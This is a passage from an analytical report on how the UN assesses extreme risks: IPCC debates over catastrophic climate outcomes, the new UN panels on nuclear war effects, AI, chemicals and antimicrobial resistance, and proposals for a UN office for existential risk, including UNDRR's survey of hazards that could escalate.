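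The result depends heavily on the 700 ppm assumption. Governments' stated policies at the time pointed to about 550 ppm. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that the mentions and the probabilities roughly match at this level if the special report on 1.5 °C is excluded. Excluding it is defensible, since governments requested that report and it was bound to mention 1.5 °C often. In a follow-up, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (2022), Jehn and others found that the first four assessments gave roughly equal attention to warming above and below 2 °C, while the fifth and sixth focused much more on warming below 2 °C. The Paris targets probably explain much of this shift, and a report can mention a target often without neglecting the consequences of missing it.

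Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, built a research agenda on the claim of neglect. They also cited a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 9% had a dedicated discussion of extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict. They argued that climate change could contribute to a global catastrophe in four ways:

- It has played a part in the collapse of past societies and in all five of the great mass extinctions.
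- It could set off other disasters, such as wars or epidemics.
- It could strain food, water and finance at once, until failures spread from country to country.
- It could leave humanity unable to recover from something else, such as a nuclear war.

According to the paper, around 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by about 2070 under a medium-high scenario for emissions and population, compared with some 30 million now.

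When Kemp and colleagues wrote, the IPCC had published 14 special reports, none of them on extreme or catastrophic climate change. They suggested widening a proposed report on tipping points to cover catastrophic climate change as a whole. They expected the report to prompt new research, as they say the special report on 1.5 °C of warming did.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study catastrophic climate outcomes but denied that these were neglected. By their count, the highest-emissions scenarios made up about half of all scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on impacts, although many researchers now consider those scenarios implausible. They also objected to the scenario behind the 2 billion figure because it assumes that the world still relies heavily on coal in 2100 and has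 no climate policy. They preferred one that leads to 2.1–3.5 °C of warming. They warned that fear of catastrophe has led to terrible policies before, such as forced sterilisation in response to forecasts of overpopulation.

Kemp and colleagues conceded in their *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) that emissions that high look unlikely. But the same temperatures could occur if the Earth responded more strongly than expected, or if emissions continued for longer. They also said that catastrophe does not require extreme warming, since a fragile society might collapse at a lower temperature. To illustrate this, they divided the risk into five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, impacts, social fragility and human reactions. If each layer had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would still be about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵).

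The 99% figure in that calculation is invented. The calculation also treats a failure in any one layer as a catastrophe, even though high emissions do harm only through the other layers.

Burgess and colleagues have the stronger argument on warming itself, since studies of impacts at around 4 °C are common. But a study can model crops at 4 °C without examining whether states would survive the failed harvests, so counting scenarios doesn't show that anyone has examined that question. Benjamin Preston, a lead author on two IPCC assessments, noted in Modern Diplomacy that the IPCC has no definition of a catastrophic or existential risk, and proposed adding both terms to the standard wording that IPCC authors use to grade risks.

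Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, raised a different worry, that the agenda could make climate change look unsolvable and so discourage action. This is possible, but Kemp and colleagues had already pointed out that studies comparing hopeful and fearful messages give mixed results.

Governments have not taken up the proposed special report. The seventh assessment cycle includes a special report on cities, along with methodology reports on carbon dioxide removal and short-lived pollutants, according to Carbon Brief. Governments finished agreeing on the content of every planned report in October 2025, EnviroNews Nigeria reported. The outline of the physical science report has a chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and unlikely but high-impact events, but a full report on catastrophe, including its effects on societies, would probably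 have to wait for the eighth cycle.

### A panel on pandemics

Carlson and colleagues want a similar panel for pandemics. The World Health Organization already has several expert groups, but most have 10 to 30 members and a narrow task. Health bodies also tend to study the most recent outbreak. After Covid-19 they focused heavily on diseases that jump from wild animals, though the next pandemic could be influenza from farms or a sexually transmitted infection. A standing panel with hundreds of scientists could study all of these threats between emergencies.

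Bangladesh and a group of African countries proposed such a panel early in the talks on the WHO pandemic agreement. The idea disappeared after the sixth negotiating session, and negotiators also cut a smaller expert committee from the text. Governments could still create the panel through the General Assembly, the WHO's own assembly or a separate agreement.

Above all, Carlson and colleagues stress that a pandemic panel should work faster than the IPCC. If it copied the IPCC's full process, its first report might not appear until the late 2030s. They suggest starting with a quick survey of the field, using workshop reports for urgent threats such as bird flu, and having WHO groups keep reviews up to date between the large assessments. They also propose paying part of some authors' salaries and giving everyone access to journals.

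They are less sure how independent a panel should be. A panel that avoids criticising governments might look timid, given public anger at how they handled Covid-19, but governments may refuse to create one that can challenge their decisions.

### Little data and military secrets

The IPCC doesn't run its own models and depends on published research. This works for climate change, where scientists publish thousands of papers a year, but less well for a super-eruption or a new kind of AI system, where there might be little research to review. Kemp and colleagues point out that even the IPCC's sixth assessment had very few publications on catastrophic scenarios to draw on.

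The special report is probably the feature that would help most where evidence is thin. Announcing a topic several years ahead gives scientists a reason to work on it, and IPCC authors who find a gap often write the missing papers together in time for the final draft. A panel on extreme risks would also need to accept other kinds of evidence. Kemp and colleagues suggest structured surveys of expert opinion and a set of standard catastrophe scenarios that research teams could test.

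Secrecy is a harder problem because outside reviewers cannot check a claim about a weapons programme if the evidence is classified, and the delegates who could correct it work for the governments that classified it. Open review would still work for assessing the consequences of a disaster. In the early 1980s, scientists modelled nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow a nuclear war, and their results added to public pressure for disarmament. A panel could assess what such a war would do to harvests without seeing war plans, but it could say much less about how likely the war is.

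Line-by-line approval by consensus is the feature least suited to military subjects. One nuclear-armed state could strike out a sentence it disliked, or block a whole chapter when governments approved the outline. Workshop reports would avoid only the problem of deleted sentences. The IPCC also lets observer organisations and its bureau nominate authors. That practice would matter more for military subjects than it does for climate change, because a government with secrets to protect could otherwise nominate only scientists from its own weapons laboratories.

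## Expert panels on single threats set up since 2024

In December 2024 the General Assembly set up a panel of experts on the effects of nuclear war, whose reports do not need line-by-line approval. It added a similar panel on AI in August 2025. Governments founded a panel on chemicals, waste and pollution in June 2025. In September 2024 they asked four international agencies to set up a panel on antimicrobial resistance, the growing ability of germs to survive the drugs that doctors and farmers use against them.

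### The vote on nuclear war

The idea for the nuclear panel came from the scientific advisers to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. In 2023 they recommended a new UN study, according to Scientific American's *We Need a U.N. Study of the Effects of Nuclear War*. The UN's previous study dated from 1988, and climate models have improved greatly since. Ireland and New Zealand led the effort, and 20 states submitted a draft resolution on 15 October 2024. The General Assembly adopted it ten weeks later as Resolution 79/238.

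The UN General Assembly adopted *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions and 25 states not voting. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted no. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote yes. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan abstained, and the United States, which had abstained in committee, did not vote. The committee had backed the draft by 144 to 3. The lower total in December probably reflects the date, Christmas Eve, more than any change of mind.

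France and the United Kingdom reportedly tried to get other NATO members to vote no at the committee stage. Acheson (2024) notes in *Multilateralism, Not Militarism*, a commentary for the disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will, that the attempt failed. In the final vote, 20 NATO members abstained and nine voted yes, including Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, which are all thought to host American nuclear bombs.

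This vote is a useful test of the 90% rule that Bressler and Alstott want for their panel. The Assembly ignores abstentions when it counts a majority, so 98% of the votes were in favour. If abstentions had counted, the figure would have been 81%, and the proposal would have failed under a 90% rule. Abstaining was also easy, because three "no" votes could not stop the panel. If a small group could have blocked the decision, some of those 20 NATO members might have voted no.

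In *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, David Riley, the British ambassador for disarmament, explained his government's vote. He said that governments had recognised since at least 1968 that a nuclear war would be devastating, that there was already plenty of research, and that a panel could not produce new evidence or bring disarmament closer. He also called the panel's objectives ill-defined and hoped that voluntary contributions would cover its costs.

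The objection that the effects of nuclear war are already known is reasonable for blast, burns and radiation near the target, but much weaker for countries far from the fighting. Researchers still disagree about how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, how far temperatures would fall and how many people would starve. Even without new research, a panel could tell governments which estimates most specialists accept.

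Acheson draws the harsher conclusion that the opponents know how destructive their weapons are and do not want the public to find out. Riley's statement doesn't support this, since Riley treats the devastation as common knowledge. A government could also oppose the panel because it expects campaigners to use the report against nuclear deterrence, as Acheson hopes they will.

The British position had not changed a year later. In December 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would reconsider its decision not to join the panel. In *Nuclear Weapons*, the minister, Chapman (2025), repeated an answer from February that further research could not change anyone's understanding of the horror of nuclear war. No state can join the panel, because its members, including its British vice-chair, Andrew Haines, serve as individuals.

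### What the nuclear panel may study

The panel has 21 unpaid members. Governments, scientific institutions and individuals could nominate candidates, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, chose the members in July 2025. The members elected their chair, Ana María Cetto, a Mexican physicist and former deputy director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Under the UN General Assembly's resolution, the panel on nuclear war examines the physical effects and social consequences of such a war, from the first days to several decades later and from the local to the planetary scale. It can commission new studies, including computer models, as well as review existing research, so its mandate is wider than the IPCC's. It must publish a report that gives key conclusions and lists subjects that need more research. The resolution requires the panel to work "free from political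 influence" and has no procedure for governments to approve or amend the report. The Assembly will only "consider" it in 2027.

The mandate covers only what happens after the first weapon explodes, not how likely a war is, which policies make one more likely, or what nuclear-armed states should do about their arsenals. This avoids most of the problem of military secrecy, but it also means that the finished report won't give a full risk estimate, because it will cover the severity of a war but not its probability.

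The panel costs little and has little funding. The United Nations reported that its budget delegates considered a request for nearly $800,000 for 2025 to cover five disarmament projects, including the panel. The resolution provides meeting space for up to ten days of consultations a year in 2025 and 2026, and encourages governments to contribute money, data or a venue.

The panel split into three groups at its first full meeting, in September 2025, according to *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (Cetto, 2025), which was given to the Assembly's disarmament committee the following month. The first group studies the explosions, fires, radiation and the climate. The second studies the direct harm to people, ecosystems and farming. The third studies how the damage spreads through trade, finance, government and infrastructure. The groups planned to meet every two to three weeks, and one member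 acts as scientific secretary to keep their methods consistent.

The panel held a public consultation in New York on 30 April 2026, during the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* records calls for more outside expertise and for regular contact with campaign groups. The UN calendar listed a further session in Geneva in mid-September. In November, *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), by the scientists' organisation Pugwash, still described the assessment as work in progress. The panel has no findings yet, so it is not known whether it will settle any of the disputes about soot and famine.

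The panel's own supporters could damage its reputation. In May 2026, the UN's disarmament chief said it was not enough to repeat that a nuclear war cannot be won, and that "we must explain why" (UNODA, 2026). The evidence may well support that conclusion, but the panel had not yet reported, and governments that doubt its impartiality could quote the remark against it.

### The AI panel and the Global Dialogue

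*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a group of UN advisers, recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments. The UN General Assembly created both in August 2025, according to Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*. They are the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution, 79/325, passed without a vote.

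The Secretary-General proposes the panel's 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. As with the nuclear panel, a country with a major stake in the subject objected but could not block the panel.

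The members serve in a personal capacity. Their co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Each year the panel must summarize existing research relevant to policy, without recommending any policies, and present the summary to the Dialogue. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, the two bodies complement each other because the panel establishes facts that all countries can refer to, and the Dialogue gives the UN's 193 member states, companies, academics and civil society a place to discuss them.

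Resolution 79/325 restricts both bodies to non-military uses of AI. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Guterres told the Security Council that integrating AI into the command and control of nuclear weapons would be "a recipe for catastrophe". Neither the AI panel nor the nuclear panel has a clear mandate to study this, because the AI panel may not examine military systems and the nuclear panel deals with what happens after a war has started. Supporters of an all-hazards body have this kind of gap in mind.

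### The first AI report

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed the members. Bressler and Alstott's procedure would take close to two years. The AI panel had a somewhat easier task, since its report is a 59-page survey and the members could draw on plenty of recent reviews. Bengio, one of the members, had already led the International AI Safety Report, a similar assessment outside the UN. But comments and votes by governments take up much of the time in Bressler and Alstott's procedure, and the AI panel had neither.

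The report covers seven areas, including the state of the science, the economy, security, human rights and democracy, and child safety. According to *From AI to 'killer robots'*, an article by the UN's information centre for western Europe (UNRIC), the report warns of catastrophic harm from AI, either through human misuse or without human involvement. It also describes the technology as outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt.

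That is a direct statement about extreme risk in an official UN assessment, and delegates had no chance to soften it. It is unclear whether it would have passed an IPCC-style approval session.

Readers took different things from the report. IISD, a Canadian research institute that follows UN negotiations, led with the warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* emphasised unequal access and the investment countries need to share in the benefits. According to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Guterres singled out the speed of development, the concentration of power and the persuasiveness of AI-generated falsehoods, but not catastrophic harm. A report covering all of AI lets readers choose which issues to emphasise, and a mandate limited to global catastrophe would leave less room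 for that.

According to Mila, Bengio's research institute, the co-chairs called the report a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that develop no AI. They presented it at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. If that is even roughly right, the meeting reached many governments that earlier AI summits had left out.

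The Dialogue was not meant to produce a treaty, as Gulf Daily News noted. The panel therefore has a guaranteed audience, but no negotiation depends on its findings. This may be one reason it has avoided anything like the IPCC's fight over its timetable.

The next annual report is due before the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel can publish short briefs in the meantime, and on 22 November 2026 it released one about helping countries build their own AI expertise. In it, the panel recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages, because models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles.

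### Guterres's call for a global framework

The day after that brief came out, Guterres asked governments to go beyond assessment. At the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, co-hosted by Barbados and the UN, he urged them to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

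The UN's news service, in a text republished by allAfrica (2026), quotes a milder request for member states to "begin discussions" on a framework. The two versions are compatible, but a government could claim to have met the milder request after a single meeting.

The framework would include:

- shared safety measures and common approaches to testing
- basic transparency requirements for developers
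- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for countries that cannot yet put these into practice.

Guterres also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. At the Security Council the next day, he presented the panel and the Dialogue as the starting point for all this, and said the companies building AI must be accountable, as makers of aircraft and medicines are.

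Oversight of companies' models is a far bigger request than a yearly report. Making it binding would normally take a treaty, and the United States has objected even to the panel. The timetable also looks optimistic, since governments took about 11 months to turn the advisers' 2024 report into a resolution that imposes no duties. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to argue for the oversight.

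The summit's participants had very different priorities. Its final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and wanted this to be a condition of sale. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, argued by video that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a separate declaration on AI security, before selling in a market. Either condition could work without a global treaty, though a small country such as Barbados has less bargaining power than the European Union.

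### Chemicals and drug-resistant infections

The other two panels deal with slower harms that rarely appear on lists of existential risks, but they show what happens when governments design a panel in more detail.

The UN Environment Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, decided in March 2022 that there should be a panel on chemicals, waste and pollution. Governments hoped to finish designing it by the end of 2024. They founded it in June 2025 in Punta del Este, Uruguay, but left some detailed rules, including those on experts' conflicts of interest, for later. Conflict-of-interest rules matter more here than in most fields because chemical companies employ many of the people who know the most about their products.

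This panel follows the model of the IPCC and IPBES. Governments run it through a plenary, and its reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

Governments gave up more control over the panel on antimicrobial resistance. In a September 2024 declaration, they invited the UN's food, environment and health agencies and the World Organisation for Animal Health to establish an independent panel in 2025. The agencies were to consult all member states about the panel's membership, mandate and reports, and to use existing resources.

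### What governments accepted and what they withheld

| | Nuclear war | AI | Chemicals, waste and pollution | Antimicrobial resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | Secretary-General | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Governments, through the plenary | For the four agencies to settle after consulting states |
| Do governments approve the text? | No | No | Expected for summaries | Not settled in the declaration |
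| Are recommendations allowed? | Resolution mentions only conclusions and research needs | No policy prescriptions | No policy prescriptions | Not settled in the declaration |
| Who pays | UN budget and voluntary contributions | UN provides the secretariat | Voluntary contributions | Existing resources of the agencies |
| How long creation took | 10 weeks from draft to resolution; 7 more months to appoint members | About 11 months from advisers' report to resolution; 6 more to appoint members | 39 months from decision to founding | Request in September 2024, for creation in 2025 |

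The nuclear and AI panels took the least time to create, although their subjects are the most sensitive. This was partly because they needed only a resolution and their sponsors did not wait for the most powerful states to agree. The chemicals panel took more than three years because governments negotiated the details of the institution, including its committees and procedures.

Governments also let experts publish on nuclear war and AI without approving the text, although they argue over single words in IPCC summaries. They seem more willing to give up approval of the text when a report has no immediate legal consequences. They kept a larger role for themselves in the chemicals panel, whose findings could influence bans under existing treaties. With so few cases, this is only a plausible pattern. If it holds, governments would want more control over the AI panel's wording once a framework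 like the one Guterres proposes began to rely on the panel's reports.

Governments were fairly consistent in what they withheld. None of the resolutions gives a panel authority to tell a particular state what to do, and the AI panel cannot examine weapons. The nuclear panel has no mandate beyond its 2027 report, so there is nobody to update its findings when the models improve. A few years after Covid-19, negotiators also dropped the proposed panel on pandemics.

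## Proposals for a UN office for existential risk

Each of the new expert panels covers one subject, and nobody at the UN is responsible for spotting extreme risks that none of them covers. Two groups have proposed a permanent office to do this. Neither office exists, but the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) has already done some of the preparatory work and is the most likely host for one.

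### The 2017 proposal

*Existential Risk* (2017) suggested a UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction. Sebastian Farquhar and five colleagues wrote the report for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, and Finland's foreign ministry paid for it.

The office would mainly coordinate the work of UN bodies, because existential risk touches the mandates of many of them and each can assume that another is dealing with a problem. Its staff would also support research, connect researchers with the parts of the UN that deal with states engaged in risky activities, and alert the whole UN system if a new threat appeared suddenly.

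If a laboratory found a way to use AI to make a dangerous virus much easier to build, for example, the WHO would focus on outbreaks and the Biological Weapons Convention's small support unit would focus on the treaty. The UN's AI panel could summarize the research but not examine military uses. The proposed office would bring these groups together and make sure someone warned governments.

The proposal is three paragraphs long and does not specify a budget, staff numbers or legal powers, so it is much less developed than Bressler and Alstott's design for a scientific panel.

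Farquhar and colleagues thought the office should begin as a team inside an existing body. They suggested UNDRR (then called UNISDR) or OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, but acknowledged that both tend to focus on disasters that happen regularly. The team could become a separate office once it could operate independently, or if new technologies made the risks larger.

They also mentioned an alternative, a high-level panel appointed by the Secretary-General. Such panels are groups of prominent people who write recommendations and then disband. This option looks better now than it did in 2017, because the UN's AI panel began as a recommendation from a group of advisers. The Secretary-General could appoint advisers on existential risk without a vote, and they could recommend an office in the same way. But if governments ignored the recommendation, there would still be nobody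 watching for new threats.

### How 107 ideas became three

A UN office for existential risk was one of 107 ideas for reducing existential risk that the Global Priorities Project team collected in 2016. The ideas came from the team's brainstorming, a workshop in Oxford and a joint session with researchers from Cambridge. The team removed duplicates and ideas that were too vague, too narrow or largely unrelated to the international community.

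Team members then separately scored the remaining ideas on how hard each would be to carry out, how much good it would do, and how much money and effort it already received. The 15 highest-scoring ideas went forward, along with two others from categories the top 15 had missed.

One of these 17 was a "UN existential risk centre" to manage existential risk. The team made it part of a broader idea, building international attention to existential risk, which also included training courses for diplomats, lobbying the UN, and giving future generations more weight in government decisions.

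The team studied that broader idea in depth, along with five others, and made it one of three final recommendations. The other two were rules for research on solar geoengineering and international planning for engineered pandemics. The report therefore lists the office as the last of five ways to build attention, after declarations, further reports, training courses and political representation for future generations. The office's proposed role had also narrowed from managing the risks to coordinating work on them.

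When it was considering 17 ideas, the team rejected a separate UN forecasting body, partly because a general organisation for existential risk could decide for itself how much forecasting to do. This reasoning slightly supports the case for a UN office for existential risk.

The selection shows what a few specialists thought was promising, and they expected that another group would have produced a different list. They had no good way to estimate what attention-building would accomplish. They wrote that every option of this kind could achieve its immediate aim and still "lead to no tangible results", but they also thought the same efforts might prove decisive, for example by persuading one senior official to make extinction risk their life's work.

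### Could a weak office make things worse?

The Global Priorities Project team, which proposed the office, also raised the most serious objection to it. They warned that a weak institution might make everyone else feel that existential risk was no longer their problem, without having the power to do anything about it. They had the same worry about a commissioner for future generations. If one official is responsible for thinking about the future, other departments may stop doing so, and the future could get less attention than before.

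For instance, a WHO official who plans for severe pandemics might leave the worst scenarios to the new office. If the office had five staff and no authority over health ministries, it could not run the exercises or organise the stockpiles that the WHO might have. Governments would be less prepared, although the UN would appear to be doing more.

It is hard to say how likely this is. Some countries have created institutions for future generations, such as Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future and Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, but little evidence was found on how well they work.

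The objection also assumes that other agencies already pay attention to extreme risks. Sundaram and Mani point out that institutions may not recognise that problems within their remit could become catastrophic. An agency cannot hand over a responsibility it has never accepted. False reassurance is therefore a bigger concern for pandemics, where the WHO already has a central role, than for super-eruptions, where no global organisation has a mandate.

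This warning is in some tension with the plan to start small. A new team inside another agency would have little money or influence in its early years, which is when false reassurance would be most likely. Requiring each UN agency to report regularly to the office on its own worst-case planning could reduce the danger, because each agency would remain responsible for that planning. The General Assembly could order the UN's own programmes to report, but it could only ask autonomous agencies such as the WHO.

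The team expected other difficulties too. Agencies might argue over who was in charge of a particular risk. The office would need steady funding, and to get it, the staff would have to show results and promise not to take money from existing institutions. Showing results would be difficult because success would mean that no catastrophe happened. The team thought the office might also need a member state to champion it but did not suggest one.

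### The Office of Strategic Threats

The second proposal came from the Millennium Project, an international network of people who study the future. The proposal grew out of World Future Day on 1 March 2021, a 24-hour online conversation among about a thousand experts from 65 countries. *Proposed UN Office of Strategic Threats* (April 2021) described an office that would identify and monitor long-term threats to human survival, study how they might combine, and coordinate efforts to prevent them.

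The proposal left out water shortages, ethnic violence and the concentration of wealth, because these do not threaten humanity with extinction. It listed ten threats that supposedly do:

- a weapon of mass destruction made and used by one person, most likely with synthetic biology
- loss of control over future AI
- nuclear escalation and proliferation
- uncontrollable pandemics
- catastrophic global warming
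- an asteroid collision
- a weakening of the Earth's magnetic field
- solar gamma-ray bursts
- malicious nanotechnology, including "gray goo", or tiny machines that copy themselves without limit
- an accident at a particle accelerator.

The list includes engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which are on almost every researcher's list, but also accelerator accidents, which physicists who have examined them consider a negligible danger. "Solar gamma-ray bursts" looks like a mistake, since the bursts that could threaten life on Earth come from dying or colliding stars far beyond the solar system. The list omits super-volcanoes. The Millennium Project gave no probabilities and did not rank the threats, so an office that took the list as its mandate would first have to decide which threats to work on.

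In June 2021 the network published an open letter to the Secretary-General, António Guterres, headed *200 leaders call for new UN Office to coordinate global research*. The network asked for his help in getting the General Assembly to pass a resolution that September, which would tell UN staff to study whether an office was feasible. It did not ask him to create the office. The office described in the letter would coordinate research, a more modest job than coordinating prevention, as the April proposal had suggested.

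Only a government can propose such a resolution, and the Millennium Project acknowledged that it needed governments' support. The letter reached Guterres on 2 September with more than 200 signatures (Di Berardo, 2022, *Updates on the Open Letter to the UN Secretary-General*). The Assembly's new session opened 12 days later, leaving very little time to find a sponsor.

Guterres responded by asking Jerome Glenn, who chairs the Millennium Project, to meet the head of strategic planning in the Secretary-General's office and the staff carrying out *Our Common Agenda*. This was Guterres's 2021 plan for reforming the UN, and it included regular reports on global risks. By March 2022 the Millennium Project had drafted an expert survey on how to put the plan's foresight proposals into practice, and was waiting for a UN review before going ahead.

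In the same update, which Di Berardo posted, Glenn told the signatories that the "thrust" of the proposed office was now in *Our Common Agenda*. The passage he quoted calls for an effort to define and identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, and for governments to act without waiting for agreed definitions, but it does not propose an office. Guterres published *Our Common Agenda* eight days after receiving the letter, so the letter probably had little influence on it.

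Glenn also urged the signatories to lobby their foreign ministers, so that the plan would not be "left on the shelf to gather dust". As of early December 2026, there is no sign that any government has put forward the resolution or that the UN has carried out the study.

A feasibility study would have cost governments very little, so the lack of a sponsor suggests that the office itself has poor prospects. Twenty states supported the draft resolution for the panel on nuclear war, whereas the Millennium Project had the support of many experts but apparently no government.

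### What UNDRR does now

UNDRR helps governments reduce the damage from disasters and tracks their progress under the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, an agreement that runs from 2015 to 2030. The framework has seven global targets and four priorities: understanding risk, governing it better, investing in prevention, and preparing to respond and rebuild.

Progress has been uneven, according to IRDR's *Accelerating the Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction* (2026), a draft by an international programme of disaster researchers. Governments have done best on reducing deaths, writing national and local strategies, and building early warning systems. They have made little or no progress on the other targets, which concern the number of people affected, economic losses, damage to infrastructure, and support for developing countries.

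UNDRR already does some of the coordination an existential risk office would need to do. Its head, Kamal Kishore, chairs a group of senior UN leaders on disaster risk. Thirty-six UN bodies took part in the group's July 2026 meeting (UNDRR, 2026). A new team at UNDRR could use this group instead of building its own network.

The Sendai Framework is poorly suited to extreme risks. It covers both small and large disasters, but the Global Priorities Project team noted that it does not discuss existential risk. The team argued that either disaster specialists would have to take up the subject or a new field would have to develop to deal with it coherently.

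How the framework measures success is also a problem. Its target on deaths compares the average death rate from disasters in 2020–2030 with the rate in 2005–2015. A catastrophe that has not happened adds nothing to the average, so governments could meet this target while the danger of an engineered pandemic rose quickly.

UNDRR describes the framework as non-binding, so it could not force a government to act on a warning. UNDRR is also limited by its usual partners, national disaster agencies, which know about floods and earthquakes but do not control nuclear weapons or regulate AI companies.

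### The search for hazards that could escalate

UNDRR has nevertheless done more on this subject than its main framework requires. In September 2023 it published *Hazards with escalation potential* with three partners: the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations worldwide; the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva; and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The Simon Institute paid for the literature review and expert survey behind it.

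UNDRR and the Science Council had catalogued 302 hazards, from flash floods to pesticides. The researchers asked experts which of these could grow into a global catastrophe, such as one that killed at least 10% of the world's population, or an existential catastrophe. They used 254 responses to calculate the share of people giving an opinion on each hazard who thought it could escalate, leaving out hazards with fewer than five opinions.

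All 26 people who gave an opinion on international armed conflict said it could escalate. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether flash floods could, with 38 saying yes and 39 saying no. The ten hazards with the most agreement made the final list. Respondents also pointed out that the catalogue lacked climate change and AI, which the researchers added as drivers that could make many other hazards worse.

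The result differs a good deal from the Millennium Project's list.

| Threat | Millennium Project | UNDRR survey |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Yes | Yes, with nuclear winter and radiation as separate entries |
| Pandemics | Yes | Yes |
| AI | Yes | Added as a driver |
| Climate change | Yes | Added as a driver |
| Volcanic eruptions | No | Yes |
| Asteroid impacts | Yes | No |
| War between states, and its environmental damage | Nuclear escalation only | Yes |
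| Infrastructure failure and insecure connected devices | No | Yes |
| Drug-resistant infections and harmful algal blooms | No | Yes |
| Nanotechnology and accelerator accidents | Yes | No |
| Weakening magnetic field and gamma-ray bursts | Yes | No |

Asteroids are oddly missing from the UNDRR list, even though the catalogue includes near-Earth objects. Too few people may have given an opinion, or agreement may have been slightly lower than for the ten hazards that made the list. The survey measured how far respondents agreed that a hazard could escalate, not how many people it might kill or how likely it is.

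A UN office for existential risk would waste much of its effort if it treated the ten hazards listed by UNDRR and its partners as equally important. For nuclear winter, they cite an estimate of up to 5 billion deaths from hunger. They describe harmful algal blooms that kill fish, poison people who eat seafood and damage coastal economies, but they give no route by which these could kill a tenth of humanity. They did not intend the hazards to be treated as equals. They say the list is neither a ranking nor complete, and they used it mainly to look for features that dangerous hazards share.

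The researchers found ten such features. These hazards can, for example, spread by themselves, cross borders, overwhelm emergency services and damage trust between governments. If this is right, some measures could help against several hazards at once. The researchers suggest looking for "circuit-breaker" actions that would slow or stop a disaster before it becomes global. Stronger health systems, for example, could keep a local outbreak from becoming a pandemic.

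They also concluded that current institutions prepare for disasters of known frequency and manageable severity, and are not fit for worst cases. They wanted governments and agencies to plan together and to prioritize the hazards that could escalate furthest, not only the most frequent ones. But none of the four governance recommendations in their summary calls for a new office. UNDRR followed up with an online event series, the *Global Risk Dialogue*, which helps spread the findings but does not give anyone a continuing duty to act on them.

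Sundaram and Mani wrote their review as part of the same project, to help prepare the 2023 publication, but it came out only in May 2025. One of its aims was to help identify which hazards with catastrophic or existential potential UNDRR should consider.

The review strengthens the case for a coordinator. Sundaram and Mani say it is almost impossible to know who would be responsible for handling a global catastrophe, because no such event has yet tested the arrangements. During Covid-19, the closest recent example, national governments mostly ran their own responses with very little coordination. The WHO gave advice but had neither the duty nor the authority to manage the crisis.

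By Sundaram and Mani's count, authors in the United States and the United Kingdom account for 64.8% of the published research on existential and global catastrophic risk, compared with 3.4% for South America and 1.1% for Africa. They also say that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on the subject, but their appendix lists centres at Kyoto University and Peking University. If the UN recruited mainly from this field, many governments would see the office as a project of a few rich countries. That would hurt the office in the General Assembly, where developing countries have most of the votes.

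### What might follow Sendai

Governments have not yet decided what will replace the Sendai Framework in 2030. IRDR expects negotiations to begin in 2027 and says that any new framework will need broad political consensus. Sendai replaced the earlier Hyogo Framework (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025*, 2025), so governments have a regular chance to change the scope. The coming talks are probably the best opportunity in years for people who want UNDRR to deal with extreme risks.

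Early signs suggest a modest change at most. Researchers at IRDR want more work on emerging risks, extreme hazards and disasters that trigger other disasters, but their research priorities do not include human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. UNDRR's *Strategic Framework 2026-2030* focuses on risk knowledge, local action, finance and readiness for recovery. Work on extreme risks could fit under risk knowledge, but it is not a separate priority.

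Money is another obstacle. At the July 2026 meeting, UN leaders discussed how to support countries with "shrinking resources" during UN reforms. Governments struggling to pay for flood defences and early warning systems may object if UNDRR spends money on super-eruptions. The objection would be weaker if the same preparations also helped with ordinary disasters, as better food reserves or emergency communications might.

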